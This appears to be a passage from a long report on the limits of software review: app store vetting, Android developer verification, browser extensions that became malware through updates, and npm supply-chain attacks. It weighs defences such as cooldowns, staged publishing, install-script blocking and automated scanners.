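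That is plausible but unproven, because harmful apps also got through before the surge. A more likely example of rushed review is a browser add-on whose advertising image claimed 4.9 stars before it had enough ratings to show a score. MacTechNews' *Lange Wartezeit und trotzdem Betrug* notes that reviewers are supposed to check such images. A few more minutes would probably have exposed the claim. Extra time would have helped less with an app that behaves well until it has been approved.

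Much of the burden of app review falls on honest developers. Friedman argues that reviewing bug fixes for established apps takes time away from catching fakes, and proposes lighter review for trusted developers. This would free reviewer time where rejections are rarest. But an attacker who takes over a trusted developer's account would get the same light review, and the trust placed in the npm package axios did not protect its users. A reader of Tsai's blog objects that the scheme would also shut out small newcomers.

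Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, expects Apple to start charging developers for some submissions. He predicts that the first submission will stay free, along with perhaps four updates a year for each app, and that Apple will charge a fee for faster review. That would give developers a reason to submit less often, but it might also lead them to hold back small security fixes until they had a bigger update to send.

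### How Google's store added checks

When Google opened Android Market, now Google Play, in October 2008, developers could publish apps without prior approval. In February 2012 Google announced Bouncer, software that scanned the store for malicious apps without making developers wait for approval. In March 2015 it disclosed that people had begun reviewing apps before publication several months earlier, about six years after the store opened.

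In 2026 Google seemed to be keeping up with app submissions better than Apple. Developers told Mobilegamer.biz that Google's review times had hardly changed, and one had five apps waiting more than a week at Apple that Google had approved within 24 hours. Google may have more reviewers or better software, or it may check apps less closely, and approval times alone aren't enough to tell which.

Google also requires developers with newer personal accounts to find testers and run a 14-day trial before they can publish. In *The late submitter's guide to getting through app review*, Lähteenlahti advises developers to plan around this. Like STOC's videos, the requirement may deter some people who could otherwise produce a submission in an afternoon.

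### Checking who made the app

Unlike the iPhone, Android also lets people install apps from outside the official store, known as sideloading. Google's reviewers never see many of those apps, so the company uses developer verification, which requires developers to confirm their identity and register their apps with Google, wherever they distribute them.

Android's developer verification requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It will expand worldwide from January 2027, starting with seven distributors including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and reach every source of apps over the following months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer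 verification will reach every install source*). Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

The campaign group Keep Android Open objects that developers who have nothing to do with Google's store will need Google's permission to reach users. Its claim that the rule has "no opt-out" is overstated, because users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow, which involves several steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Google says these obstacles protect people from scams. The delay gives someone time to reconsider if a fraudster is pressing them to install an app, but nobody examines the app during that time.

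Verification applies default-deny to the developer's identity but not to the app's behaviour. Google doesn't have to examine every version, so the check can keep up with almost any number of updates. It should also make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, but it won't stop every dishonest developer from registering. Apple already requires developers to register and pay $99 a year to publish, and it still closed those 192,702 accounts for fraud in 2025.

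## Browser extensions that change after approval

Checking a developer's identity, as Google now does on Android, helps less when the developer sells the product to someone else, or behaves well for years before harming users. Both happen with browser extensions. An extension that blocks advertisements or corrects grammar has to read the pages its user visits, which can include email and bank accounts. The browser installs new versions automatically, usually without telling the user. Someone who installed an extension in 2019 may now be running code that a different owner wrote, under the same name and with the same ratings.

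Reviewers approve one version of an extension at a time, but users choose the extension once and keep it as it changes. Each update makes an old approval weaker evidence that the extension is safe, just as changes to an AI model weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

### Years of trust, then one update

Clean Master, a Chrome extension, had worked normally since 2018. In mid-2024 its operators issued an update that turned it into spyware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the operators changed five extensions this way, with about 300,000 installs together, and that Google had at one point featured and verified Clean Master. Google had removed all five by the time the security company Koi Security described the case in December 2025, so users may have been running the harmful version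 for up to a year and a half.

The 4.3 million in the headlines is the total for everything Koi linked to the group over seven years. Most of it comes from five other extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser, and The Hacker News says the group may have inflated its download counts.

Reviewers could not have learned from the 2018 version what its owners would do in 2024, however long they spent on it. Closer review of the 2024 update might have helped, as might monitoring the extension afterwards. Koi's researcher blames the lack of monitoring. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) quotes him describing how stores work as "trust after approval, no ongoing monitoring". Google says it does monitor published extensions, so its monitoring either missed the change or caught it on a date that the reports don't give.

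Similar cases followed in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Fake TikTok Downloader Extensions on Chrome and Edge Spy on Over 130,000* (2026) describes a group of extensions, many of which were harmless for their first 6 to 12 months. Claessens (2026), in *Installées depuis des mois, ces extensions Chrome et Edge ont fini par*, reports that about 20 Chrome and Edge extensions, some installed long before, received harmful code in an update in August. TechSpot also covered such extensions in *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026).

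Other extensions are harmful from the first day. In April 2026 the security company Socket reported 108 of them, published under five developer names. They had roughly 20,000 users in total, or about 185 each, and all were still in the Chrome store when Socket found them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Campaign Exposes User Data*. HotHardware's *Security Warning Issued As 100+ Chrome Extensions Get Caught Stealing Data* confirms that they were malicious from the start, not bought and altered later, so the first review failed to catch them. In October, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a much larger group, with 13.4 million installs.

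Google's new default limit of two extensions per publisher should make large batches harder to produce. Under that limit, five publishers could have offered only ten extensions. But publishers can ask for a higher limit, and Bay writes that most will get an immediate response.

### How long malware stayed in Chrome's store

The best measurements are now a few years old. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) studied the store from July 2020 to February 2023 and followed removals for malware until May 2023. They used ChromeStats, a service that copies the store's listings every day and keeps records of deleted extensions. They collected 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware and followed 184 extensions in which earlier researchers had found security flaws.

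The malware extensions had a total of 280 million installs, based on each one's user count when it was removed. Anyone who had several of them installed is counted several times. The total excludes malware that Google had not yet found, because the researchers relied on Google's labels.

Malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days, counted from an extension's last update to its removal. Versions with security flaws stayed for an average of 1,248 days. Hsu and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because an extension may already have been harmful before its last update. The malware figure could also be too high, because many extensions could still load new code from outside the store at the time, and so could turn harmful long after their last update. TeleApp, the malware that stayed longest, had its last update in December 2013, and Google identified it as malware in June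 2022. It may not have been harmful for all of those eight and a half years.

The flawed extensions are a different problem, because their developers mostly meant well. At least 78 of the 184 were still in the store and still flawed two years after researchers disclosed the flaws. Since researchers had already found them, reviewers did not need to, but someone still needed either to make the developers fix them or to warn users.

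User ratings did little to help spot malware. More than half of the malware extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of almost 5 out of 5, about the same as harmless extensions. Google has since decided to base ratings on more recent reviews and to end its "Featured" badge later in 2026. Those changes should stop praise for an old version from carrying over to a new one, but they won't help much if users can't tell that anything is wrong.

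Two days after *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* appeared online in June 2024, Google published *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024). The post does not mention the study, but it reports that less than 1% of installs in 2024 were found to include malware. Both sets of figures can be right, since Hsu and colleagues put the store's active users at over 1.6 billion, and 1% of that would be 16 million. Google's review may also have improved since the study ended.

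The timing of Google's figure is a bigger weakness. The figure covers installs in 2024 but dates from June of that year. If malware still took about a year to find, Google would not yet have found most of the malware people had installed that spring.

### A warning that did not reach Edge

Many developers publish the same extension for both Chrome and Edge, and Google and Microsoft review it separately. *Two Heads are Better Than One*, a February 2026 paper by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, identified 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that were still on Edge in March 2025 although Google had removed their Chrome versions for malware. They had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions. The researchers started with 6,000 matched pairs of extensions, used software to compare the code of the relevant versions, and inspected the closest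 matches by hand.

That average covers only extensions that Microsoft had missed, so it isn't the typical delay between the two stores. The researchers counted 63 Edge extensions whose Chrome versions Google had removed for malware, 26 of which had also disappeared from Edge.

Google publishes its reasons for many removals, so Microsoft could have found out why those extensions were removed. For example, Google removed a screen recorder in August 2024 for malware. The developer updated the Edge version twice soon afterwards, and that version stayed available for more than a year.

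On 16 December 2025, the researchers told Microsoft about seven extensions that were still malicious and still on Edge. Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within about a day. The researchers had already done most of the investigation, so one day understates the effort involved. Even so, more reviewers for new submissions would probably have made little difference. Microsoft could act quickly once it knew where to look, and it could have used Google's decision to find out much earlier.

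A store can also fail to apply a finding about one extension to others with the same code. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions that shared the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, in January, February and March 2023, although none of the three had changed in the meantime. A search for matching code after the first removal would have flagged the others for another review.

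When one store removes an extension, other stores could re-examine their own copies. Removing those copies automatically would be too crude. Chaudhry and colleagues could not confirm malicious behaviour in seven of the pairs of extensions they inspected, even though Google had removed the Chrome versions for malware. They also found 104 extensions that had returned to Chrome's store after such a removal. Re-examination would add little work, since the researchers narrowed almost three years of records down to 28 pairs that needed inspection by hand.

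### Reviewing every update

According to Google's *Check on your review status*, every new version of an extension goes through automated review, and people examine some of them. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) claims that updates don't get the same attention as new extensions. Both can be true, because Google's reviewers look more closely at new extensions and new developers, and they have less reason to scrutinize a small update to an old extension that adds no permissions.

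Reviewing every update as closely as a new extension would take far more reviewer time. During the period Hsu and colleagues studied, developers added about 2,700 extensions a month, or 90 a day, and updated 200 to 600 a day. Fully reviewing the updates too would have required three to eight times as many full reviews as reviewing only new extensions. The load has grown since then. In the thread Benz started in April 2026, a Google employee wrote that submissions were rising "across the board", not only for new extensions.

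Extra checks would make honest developers wait longer. In the same thread, the maker of the extension with 600,000 users reported that Google took two weeks to review its urgent fix and then rejected it because the description contained the word "free". The company said the delay cost it 12% of its subscription revenue. Google suggested that developers return to their previous version while they waited, but that doesn't work if a browser change caused the fault.

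Reviewers could concentrate on updates that look risky, but a change in the listed author's name, which may indicate a new owner, is a weak sign of malware. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of malware extensions had changed their author's name, compared with 11% of all extensions. Of the 23,033 extensions that changed author names, 235 were malware, so reviewers who checked every name change would examine about 97 harmless extensions for each harmful one. They would also miss the 80% of malware whose author's name stayed the same. Hsu and colleagues recommend looking at changes in permissions and similarities to known malware, which may narrow the search further.

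There is little direct evidence of how much any of this review prevents. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of Chrome's vetting as unexplored, and published cases reveal only failures. Google says in a post that its checks before publication stop the overwhelming majority of bad extensions, but it doesn't say how many it rejects. A waiting period before installation, which npm's users later adopted, would help only if somebody found the problem before the wait ended.

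### Keeping the reviewed code and the running code the same

Reviewing an update is of little use if the extension can fetch different code afterwards. Chrome's current extension platform, Manifest V3, therefore requires developers to include all their code in the package they submit. Reviewers can then examine the complete code, though they may still miss problems in it.

Google released Manifest V3, a new extension platform, in November 2020 and stopped accepting new extensions for the old one in January 2022. Existing extensions could stay, and 74% of extensions still used the old platform in February 2023. Some developers had trouble moving because the new platform lacked features they needed, including some that ad blockers used. Google postponed the final cut-off several times. Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’* reports that Google planned to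 start withdrawing support for the old platform in the same month it replied to the study, and that Google expected Manifest V3 to fix many of the problems the researchers had found.

The 380-day average therefore comes mostly from a time when the ban did not apply to most extensions, so it can't show whether the ban works. The ban doesn't stop harmful code from arriving in an update, as it did in the August 2026 case. It does push attackers towards updates, where reviewers at least have a chance to see the code.

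Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, forbids code from remote servers too. Trend Micro's *Google, Mozilla Crack Down on Malicious Extensions and Add-ons* reports that Mozilla banned 197 add-ons for violations that included running such code. Since 2016, standard versions of Firefox have installed only add-ons with Mozilla's digital signature. The signature proves that Mozilla issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe.

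In 2017 Mozilla began to publish most add-ons after automated checks alone, with people reviewing them later. A backlog of human reviews then no longer delays developers, but users may run an add-on before anyone has reviewed it. The change could still be worthwhile if reviewers use the freedom to start with the riskiest add-ons. Some updates still wait for approval, judging by a thread on Mozilla's forum called *Very long reviews for existing extensions (new updates)*. One participant had the impression that Mozilla's reviewers looked more carefully than Google's. This would be hard to test from outside because Mozilla, like Microsoft, does not publish its reasons for removals, so researchers can't simply repeat the Chrome study for Firefox.

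### Disabling copies that people already have

Removing an extension from a store prevents new installs but doesn't delete the copies already in people's browsers. After an ordinary takedown by Google, those copies keep working at first. If the developer hasn't fixed the violation after several weeks, Chrome disables them, but users can turn them back on. If Google finds malware, Chrome disables the extension on every device and users cannot turn it back on.

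Google's documents establish that it has this power but give no figures for how fast or how completely it works. The security company Admin By Request wrote in December 2025 that the group behind Clean Master could still reach any browser with its extensions installed. That would contradict Google's policy if Google had classed the extensions as malware, but it would be consistent with an ordinary takedown or with copies on Edge. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware that can turn your browser*) that it had removed the malicious extensions from its store, but its statement does not mention copies that people had already installed.

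The benefit of remote disabling depends heavily on how quickly somebody finds the problem. Suppose an ordinary takedown leaves harmful copies running for three more weeks. Disabling them at once would shorten the total exposure by only about 5% if discovery took 380 days, but by more than 90% if it took two days.

A wrong or late verdict also weakens the remedy. Chaudhry and colleagues describe an extension that Google removed in July 2024 without publishing a reason and labelled as malware only in March 2025. If Google treated it as an ordinary takedown until then, users could have kept running it for those eight months. Acting faster is also risky, because a mistaken malware verdict would disable a tool that people rely on and leave them no way to restore it. Chaudhry and colleagues found days on which hundreds of extensions disappeared from Chrome's store and soon returned. Developers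 may have fixed them quickly, or Google may have reversed its decision.

### Company allowlists

An employer can stop staff from installing any extension it has not approved. This applies default-deny within one organisation and leaves far fewer extensions to review. Chrome's store had nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025, but a company might need only 30. VPNCentral's *108 Chrome extensions tied to one infrastructure in large-scale data theft campaign* recommends such allowlists in response to the April 2026 case. They would probably have worked well there, since many of the 108 were games, which few employers would have had a reason to approve.

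That argument rests on how allowlists work, and VPNCentral does not compare companies with and without them. An allowlist would have been less reliable against Clean Master. A company checking the extension in 2023 would have found five years of normal behaviour and could reasonably have approved it. If the list named the extension without fixing the version, the 2024 update would then have reached every employee who had it. A company can avoid this by holding back each update until someone has examined it, but it would need its own reviewers, and its staff would wait longer for security fixes.

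## How npm came to use waiting periods and blocked defaults

Holding back every extension update until staff have examined it requires reviewers, and most projects that build on npm have none to spare. Since 2025, a growing number of them have instead waited a fixed time after a new version is published before installing it, hoping that someone else will find any problem first. Programmers call this wait a cooldown. GitHub has also begun to block by default some of the ways a new package could act on a computer as soon as it is installed.

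### How a new version spreads

Anyone can publish a package on npm in seconds. When Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) appeared in April, new versions became available worldwide immediately. Most packages have a single developer or a small team, so an attacker who takes over one account may be able to change software used in thousands of other products.

A dependency is a package that other software needs. Developers often accept a range of versions, such as any compatible release in the 1.x series, so a new release can enter a project without anyone choosing it. Dependencies also have their own dependencies. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites research showing that using an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages from other people. Datadog writes that a modern JavaScript application can pull in hundreds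 or thousands of dependencies, most of which its developers never see.

Update tools bring new releases into projects even faster. GitHub's Dependabot checks for new versions of a project's dependencies and prepares the change for developers to accept. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56% of Dependabot schedules called for daily checks and other software automatically accepted about 8% of the proposed changes. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

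Until July 2026, npm also automatically ran any install script included in a new package, with the same access to the computer as the person installing it. A harmful version could therefore steal passwords before the developer had used the package.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 attackers published harmful versions of Nx, a tool for building software. These versions stayed available for about four hours, according to Datadog. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) records that the security company Socket disclosed a worm called Shai-Hulud on 15 September. The worm stole credentials from developers who installed it and used them to publish harmful versions of more packages. Eight days after the disclosure, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA,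 reported that the worm had compromised over 500 packages.

A second Shai-Hulud campaign came to light on 24 November, according to the security company Fortinet. BeyondMachines lists packages from the software companies Zapier, Postman and PostHog among the hundreds affected. Datadog counts more than 1,300 compromised packages across the Nx attack and both Shai-Hulud campaigns.

Worms make slow removal more harmful. Each developer who installs a harmful version before npm removes it can become the source of several more harmful versions, so reviewers get more work while they are still dealing with the first reports.

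The axios attack of 31 March 2026 did not spread in this way, but it hit a far more popular package. According to the maintainer's timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) reposted to a security mailing list, the first harmful version appeared at 00:21 UTC and the second at around 01:00, about when outsiders first detected the problem. At 01:38 another member of the project proposed marking the versions as unsafe and contacted npm directly. npm removed them at 03:15, though Datadog's earlier account puts the end of the attack at 03:25. Outsiders therefore took about 40 minutes to detect the first version, and the harmful versions stayed available for more than two hours after that.

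No human reviewer could have prevented the earliest infections once the version was live. The security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after release, according to VentureBeat. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports at least 135 affected machines among those the company monitors, which are only a small sample of the machines that use axios.

Another worm, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026 and compromised more than 430 packages. The two billion installs in the title of Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, are the packages' usual monthly traffic, so the figure measures the worm's potential reach, not how many people installed it.

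### When a cooldown protects

Suppose an attacker publishes a harmful version and npm removes it after a time T. People who install new versions immediately can receive it throughout that time. People who wait for a period D after release can receive it only for the remaining T − D, or not at all if T is no longer than D. A cooldown therefore protects an installer if someone who did not wait finds the fault early enough for npm to remove the version within D.

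A one-hour cooldown would have been too short for the first harmful axios version. It would have expired at 01:21, after the first detections but almost two hours before npm removed the version. Datadog calculates that 12 hours would have been enough for both axios and Nx, but it calls that an aggressive minimum and usually recommends one week.

A seven-day wait would have protected an axios user with more than six days to spare. But if a fault stays hidden for a year, about as long as the average malware extension lasted in the older Chrome study, the same wait still leaves 358 of the 365 days of exposure. The wait also doesn't protect someone who first installs the package in the third month after release.

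npm may have slow cases of its own. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reported in October on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A three-year campaign does not establish how long any one package went unnoticed, but it suggests that not every npm attack ends within hours. Accidental security flaws would also outlast any practical cooldown, as Datadog notes.

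### How many past attacks a cooldown would have stopped

William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in a November 2025 blog post, looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that the harmful code was usually available for less than a week before someone detected it. Woodruff estimated that a cooldown would cut exposure by 80 to 90%.

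*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more detailed reconstruction of 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish harmful versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. The attacks produced 41 harmful releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours.

A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases. The other five came from two attacks, so one day would have completely stopped the remaining ten attacks. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40 releases, and a three-day cooldown would have done as well, because the longest known survival time was 2.5 days. The one remaining release is not counted as stopped because its removal time is unknown.

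These are strong results for a simple measure, but the sample includes only attacks that people discovered and wrote up. It misses undiscovered attacks, which are the most likely to outlast a waiting period. Santos-Grueiro also took only one or two packages from the largest campaigns and left out attackers who controlled a project's automated publishing system. The replay assumes that people would have found each fault just as quickly if more users had been waiting.

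### Who finds the fault if everyone waits

Paterson (2026) challenges that last assumption in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. Paterson argues that cooldowns work because people without one install the new version, get hacked and raise the alarm. Those who wait are using the others as unpaid testers without their consent. On this view, a cooldown is sensible for one project but would be unfair as a general practice, and it would stop working if everybody adopted it.

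Woodruff replied that people who wait mostly rely on security companies, which examine new packages as they appear and profit from finding malware first. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, since some people will always want the newest version.

Whether cooldowns still work once everyone uses them depends on who finds the faults. Suppose scanning companies need time s to find a fault, and users who install the version need time u to notice that something is wrong. While some users install immediately, the first report comes after s or u, whichever is shorter. If everyone waits for time D, no user can report a problem before D + u. The cooldown then works only if the scanners find the fault and npm removes the version before D ends.

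The axios case mostly supports Woodruff. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that Socket's software flagged the harmful component used in the attack within six minutes of its publication, before the first harmful axios version appeared. The security company StepSecurity detected the axios versions through its own monitoring and reported them to npm. Neither company needed an ordinary user to be harmed first. Huntress, however, learned about infections from its customers' machines, and it would lose that source of warning if all of them waited. Companies might also examine new packages less closely if attacks became rare, although nobody has tested this.

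Paterson also complains that every installation tool needs its own cooldown feature, every project has to switch it on, and a developer can bypass it by accident with one command run outside the project. Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new version for a few days before anyone can install it. During that time, scanners could examine the version, volunteers could test it, and the registry could tell all of the package's maintainers that a release was coming, which would expose many unauthorised releases. Debian, a long-established version of the Linux operating system, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition.

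Woodruff agreed that upload queues would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. Queues would also slow honest work, especially, as one of Brockmeier's readers pointed out, for developers who maintain several packages that each depend on the last. If a change has to pass through four packages in turn, and each waits seven days, it takes four weeks to reach users. Another reader proposed letting developers get a new version immediately if they request it by name, which would weaken this objection.

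The scan that npm introduced in July 2026 in effect holds new releases in an upload queue for about five minutes. This protects people who have never heard of cooldowns, but leaves almost no time for any review beyond GitHub's automated scan.

### Urgent security fixes

A cooldown also delays new versions that fix dangerous flaws. Another of Brockmeier's readers argued that AI models make this delay riskier, because an attacker can use one to identify the flaw from the fix and work out how to exploit it. Others replied that most reported flaws don't affect most users, and that a few days' delay is usually an acceptable risk.

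The common compromise is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub. npm's optional cooldown can block security fixes. According to the version 12 change list, npm warns developers when this happens and lets them exempt chosen packages, so a developer has to notice the warning and act on it.

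Exempting security fixes from the waiting period works only if the tool can identify an update as a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of projects that use the Java registry Maven, explains that Dependabot proposes a security update only after someone has published an advisory about the flaw. If a maintainer releases the fix first and publishes the advisory a week later, or never publishes one, Dependabot treats the fix as an ordinary update and applies the waiting period.

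The added delay may not matter much. The Maven study found that projects had set Dependabot to propose ordinary updates in only 8.5% of the cases it examined, so a cooldown on those proposals would not have affected the rest. Many projects adopted security fixes very late even with Dependabot, so for them three more days would add little. The exceptions are products that attackers can reach directly over the internet and whose developers normally update within hours. These products face the greatest risk both from waiting for a fix and from installing a harmful version on its first day.

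### Staged publishing

Cooldowns give outsiders time to examine a release, while staged publishing, which GitHub made generally available in May 2026, requires approval from the package's own maintainer. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes how a new version waits in a queue and can't be installed until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, a separate proof of identity such as a code from a phone. This applies even if an automated system uploaded the version.

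This gate does not require anyone to review the release. The second factor is evidence that someone with the maintainer's credentials approved it, but not that this person read the code or that the code is safe. A busy maintainer may approve an update without reading it, and a maintainer who means harm will approve their own harmful update. Tanaka and colleagues mention the npm packages colors, faker and node-ipc, whose legitimate maintainers published destructive updates as a protest.

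ChainDrop exposed the same limit in a related kind of proof called provenance, a signed record of the automated process that built a version. ChainDrop's harmful versions had valid provenance, which correctly identified where they came from.

Staged publishing should help most when an attacker has only some of a maintainer's credentials. In six of the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the attacker held only a publishing token, a stored key that lets software publish without a person present. Staged publishing, which requires a second factor, could have stopped those six attacks if the packages had used it and blocked direct publishing. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account, and the result would have depended on whether the attacker also had the second factor.

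GitHub is gradually making human approval harder to avoid. Some tokens can currently publish without a second factor. Around January 2027, these tokens will only be able to place a version in the queue, not publish it directly, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

In June 2026 GitHub also introduced a waiting period for accounts. If someone changes the email address of a high-impact npm account or uses a recovery code, the account cannot publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to object. VentureBeat reports that the axios attacker changed the email address on the maintainer's account before publishing. If the rule had existed in March and covered that account, it would probably have delayed the release by three days.

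### What npm now blocks by default

npm is also the name of the program that developers use to install packages from the registry. Version 12 of the program, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer has approved them. It also refuses dependencies that come from two places outside the registry, unless the developer allows them: Git repositories, where programmers store code under development, and ordinary web addresses. Code from such places would not have passed through the registry's checks. Packages stored on the developer's own computer remain allowed by default, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) notes.

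npm blocks install scripts by default, with a short list of exceptions. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites research in which only 2.2% of packages had install scripts. At that rate, a project with 1,000 dependencies would have about 22 packages with scripts to consider, while reviewing all the code in all 1,000 would be impractical for most teams. Developers can save their approvals with the project, so most of the work comes at the start. Some approvals will be hasty, though, because developers whose projects stop working have a strong reason to approve whatever was blocked.

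Blocking the script does not make the rest of the package safe. Harmful code elsewhere in it can still run when the developer uses the package or ships a product that contains it. The block does delay the harm, which gives npm time to remove the version and the developer time to hear about it. But it could also weaken cooldowns. Datadog points out that people take longer to discover harmful code if it does not run during installation. If the new default leads attackers to use such code, T will rise, and waits based on past three-hour attacks may be too short.

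Stricter blocking can also stop legitimate releases from installing. pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a version whose proof of origin is weaker than that of an earlier version. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand in 2023, caused 14 of the failures. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 harmful releases, fewer than half as many as a one-day cooldown would have kept out. It may work best as a supplement to a cooldown, since it flagged all five releases that stayed available for more than a day, although Santos-Grueiro had to infer some of the publication records for those five.

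### Optional protection reaches few projects

| Protection | Introduced | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot cooldown | July 2025 | On since July 2026, three days |
| pnpm cooldown | September 2025 | On since April 2026, one day |
| npm cooldown | February 2026 | Off |
| Staged publishing | May 2026 | Off |
| Block on dependencies' install scripts | npm 12, July 2026 | On |
| Block on Git and web-address dependencies | February and May 2026 | On since npm 12 |
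| Block on packages from local files and folders | May 2026 | Off |

The dates for pnpm's default and the status of npm's own cooldown come from Stéphane Robert's blog. According to the blog, pnpm began blocking install scripts by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did.

Tanaka and colleagues measured how many projects used an optional cooldown. Among the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub, they found 1,462 active ones with a working Dependabot configuration. By 30 April 2026, ten months after the cooldown became available, 135 of them (about 9%) had used it. Uptake elsewhere was probably lower, because these are well-known projects whose developers had already configured Dependabot.

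Adoption of the cooldown grew fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, though the study cannot separate the effect of the attack from ordinary growth. Warnings seem to have helped, since 43 of the 92 projects whose reasons were clear added the cooldown for security after a code-checking tool warned them that it was missing. No project that tried the cooldown gave it up entirely, which suggests that the wait was tolerable and that most other projects had never considered it.

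Leaving the settings to each project also makes mistakes more likely. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project because its developers had tried to set a four-day wait but had written the setting's name incorrectly, so Dependabot applied no delay.

In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's automatic version updates, so projects that used them got one without doing anything. The change probably protected more of these projects than ten months of voluntary adoption had, though most earlier adopters had chosen a longer cooldown of seven days. The default covers only updates that Dependabot proposes, and about five in six of the popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues checked had no Dependabot configuration file, although some of those use other update tools.

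By default, pnpm avoids versions less than a day old, but it will install one if no older version meets the project's requirements. The wait becomes strict only when a developer sets the period explicitly. npm's own cooldown is still off by default, so a developer who runs the ordinary install command for a new package can receive a version published a few minutes earlier.

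## What automated review catches and misses

GitHub's automated scan is the only review that can finish in time for a developer who installs an npm package minutes after its release. In automated review, software, including AI models, does the checking, and people see only some of the cases. It is an obvious answer to overload because software is much easier to scale up than a staff of reviewers. How well it works depends on what the software misses and how much work it leaves for people.

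### How software examines software

The simplest scanners search a package for patterns typical of malware. GuardDog, a free tool of this kind, takes about 2.5 seconds per package, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*. Other scanners run the program in an isolated environment and record what it does, which takes longer and reveals only what happens during the test. A scanner can also compare a new version with the last one and examine only the changes. This works for an established package such as axios, but not for a new package, which has no earlier version. Machine-learning tools look for statistical similarities to past malware, and the newest tools use an AI language model to analyze the code and infer its purpose.

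Every scanner has to infer a program's purpose, but harmless and harmful programs use many of the same functions. A package that starts another program during installation may be setting up a legitimate tool or giving an attacker control of the computer. In the npm study, a scanner that flagged almost anything capable of harm caught 99% of the malware but also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages. Another, which required strong evidence of bad intent, raised almost no false alarms but caught only 46% of the malware.

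Stores usually let software decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people, as npm now does. People also set how suspicious a package must look before the scanner flags it, and they hear appeals from developers whose packages it has blocked.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a store receives 200,000 submissions, of which 1,000 (0.5%) are harmful. Its scanner catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 950 harmful submissions and misses 50, but it also flags 1,990 of the 199,000 harmless ones. Because harmless submissions are so much more common, about two thirds of the scanner's 2,940 alarms are false.

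If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, the store needs 735 hours of reviewer time, compared with 50,000 hours to read every submission at that pace. If the 200,000 submissions arrive every week, checking the alarms alone would take about 18 full-time reviewers, or 36 if submissions double. The store could block every flagged item without a human check, but it would then turn away 1,990 honest submissions, and many of those developers would appeal.

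The npm study tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. IntelGuard, which uses an AI model to compare code with reports on known malware, had the best overall score. It caught 94% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 108 harmless ones, or about 1.5%. In the test, 98% of its alarms were correct, but almost half of the packages were malicious, a far larger share than in a real registry. At the same error rates, most of its alarms in the invented store would be false.

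| 200,000 submissions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scanner, 0.5% harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,990 | 68% |
| Invented scanner, 0.1% harmful | 190 | 10 | 1,998 | 91% |
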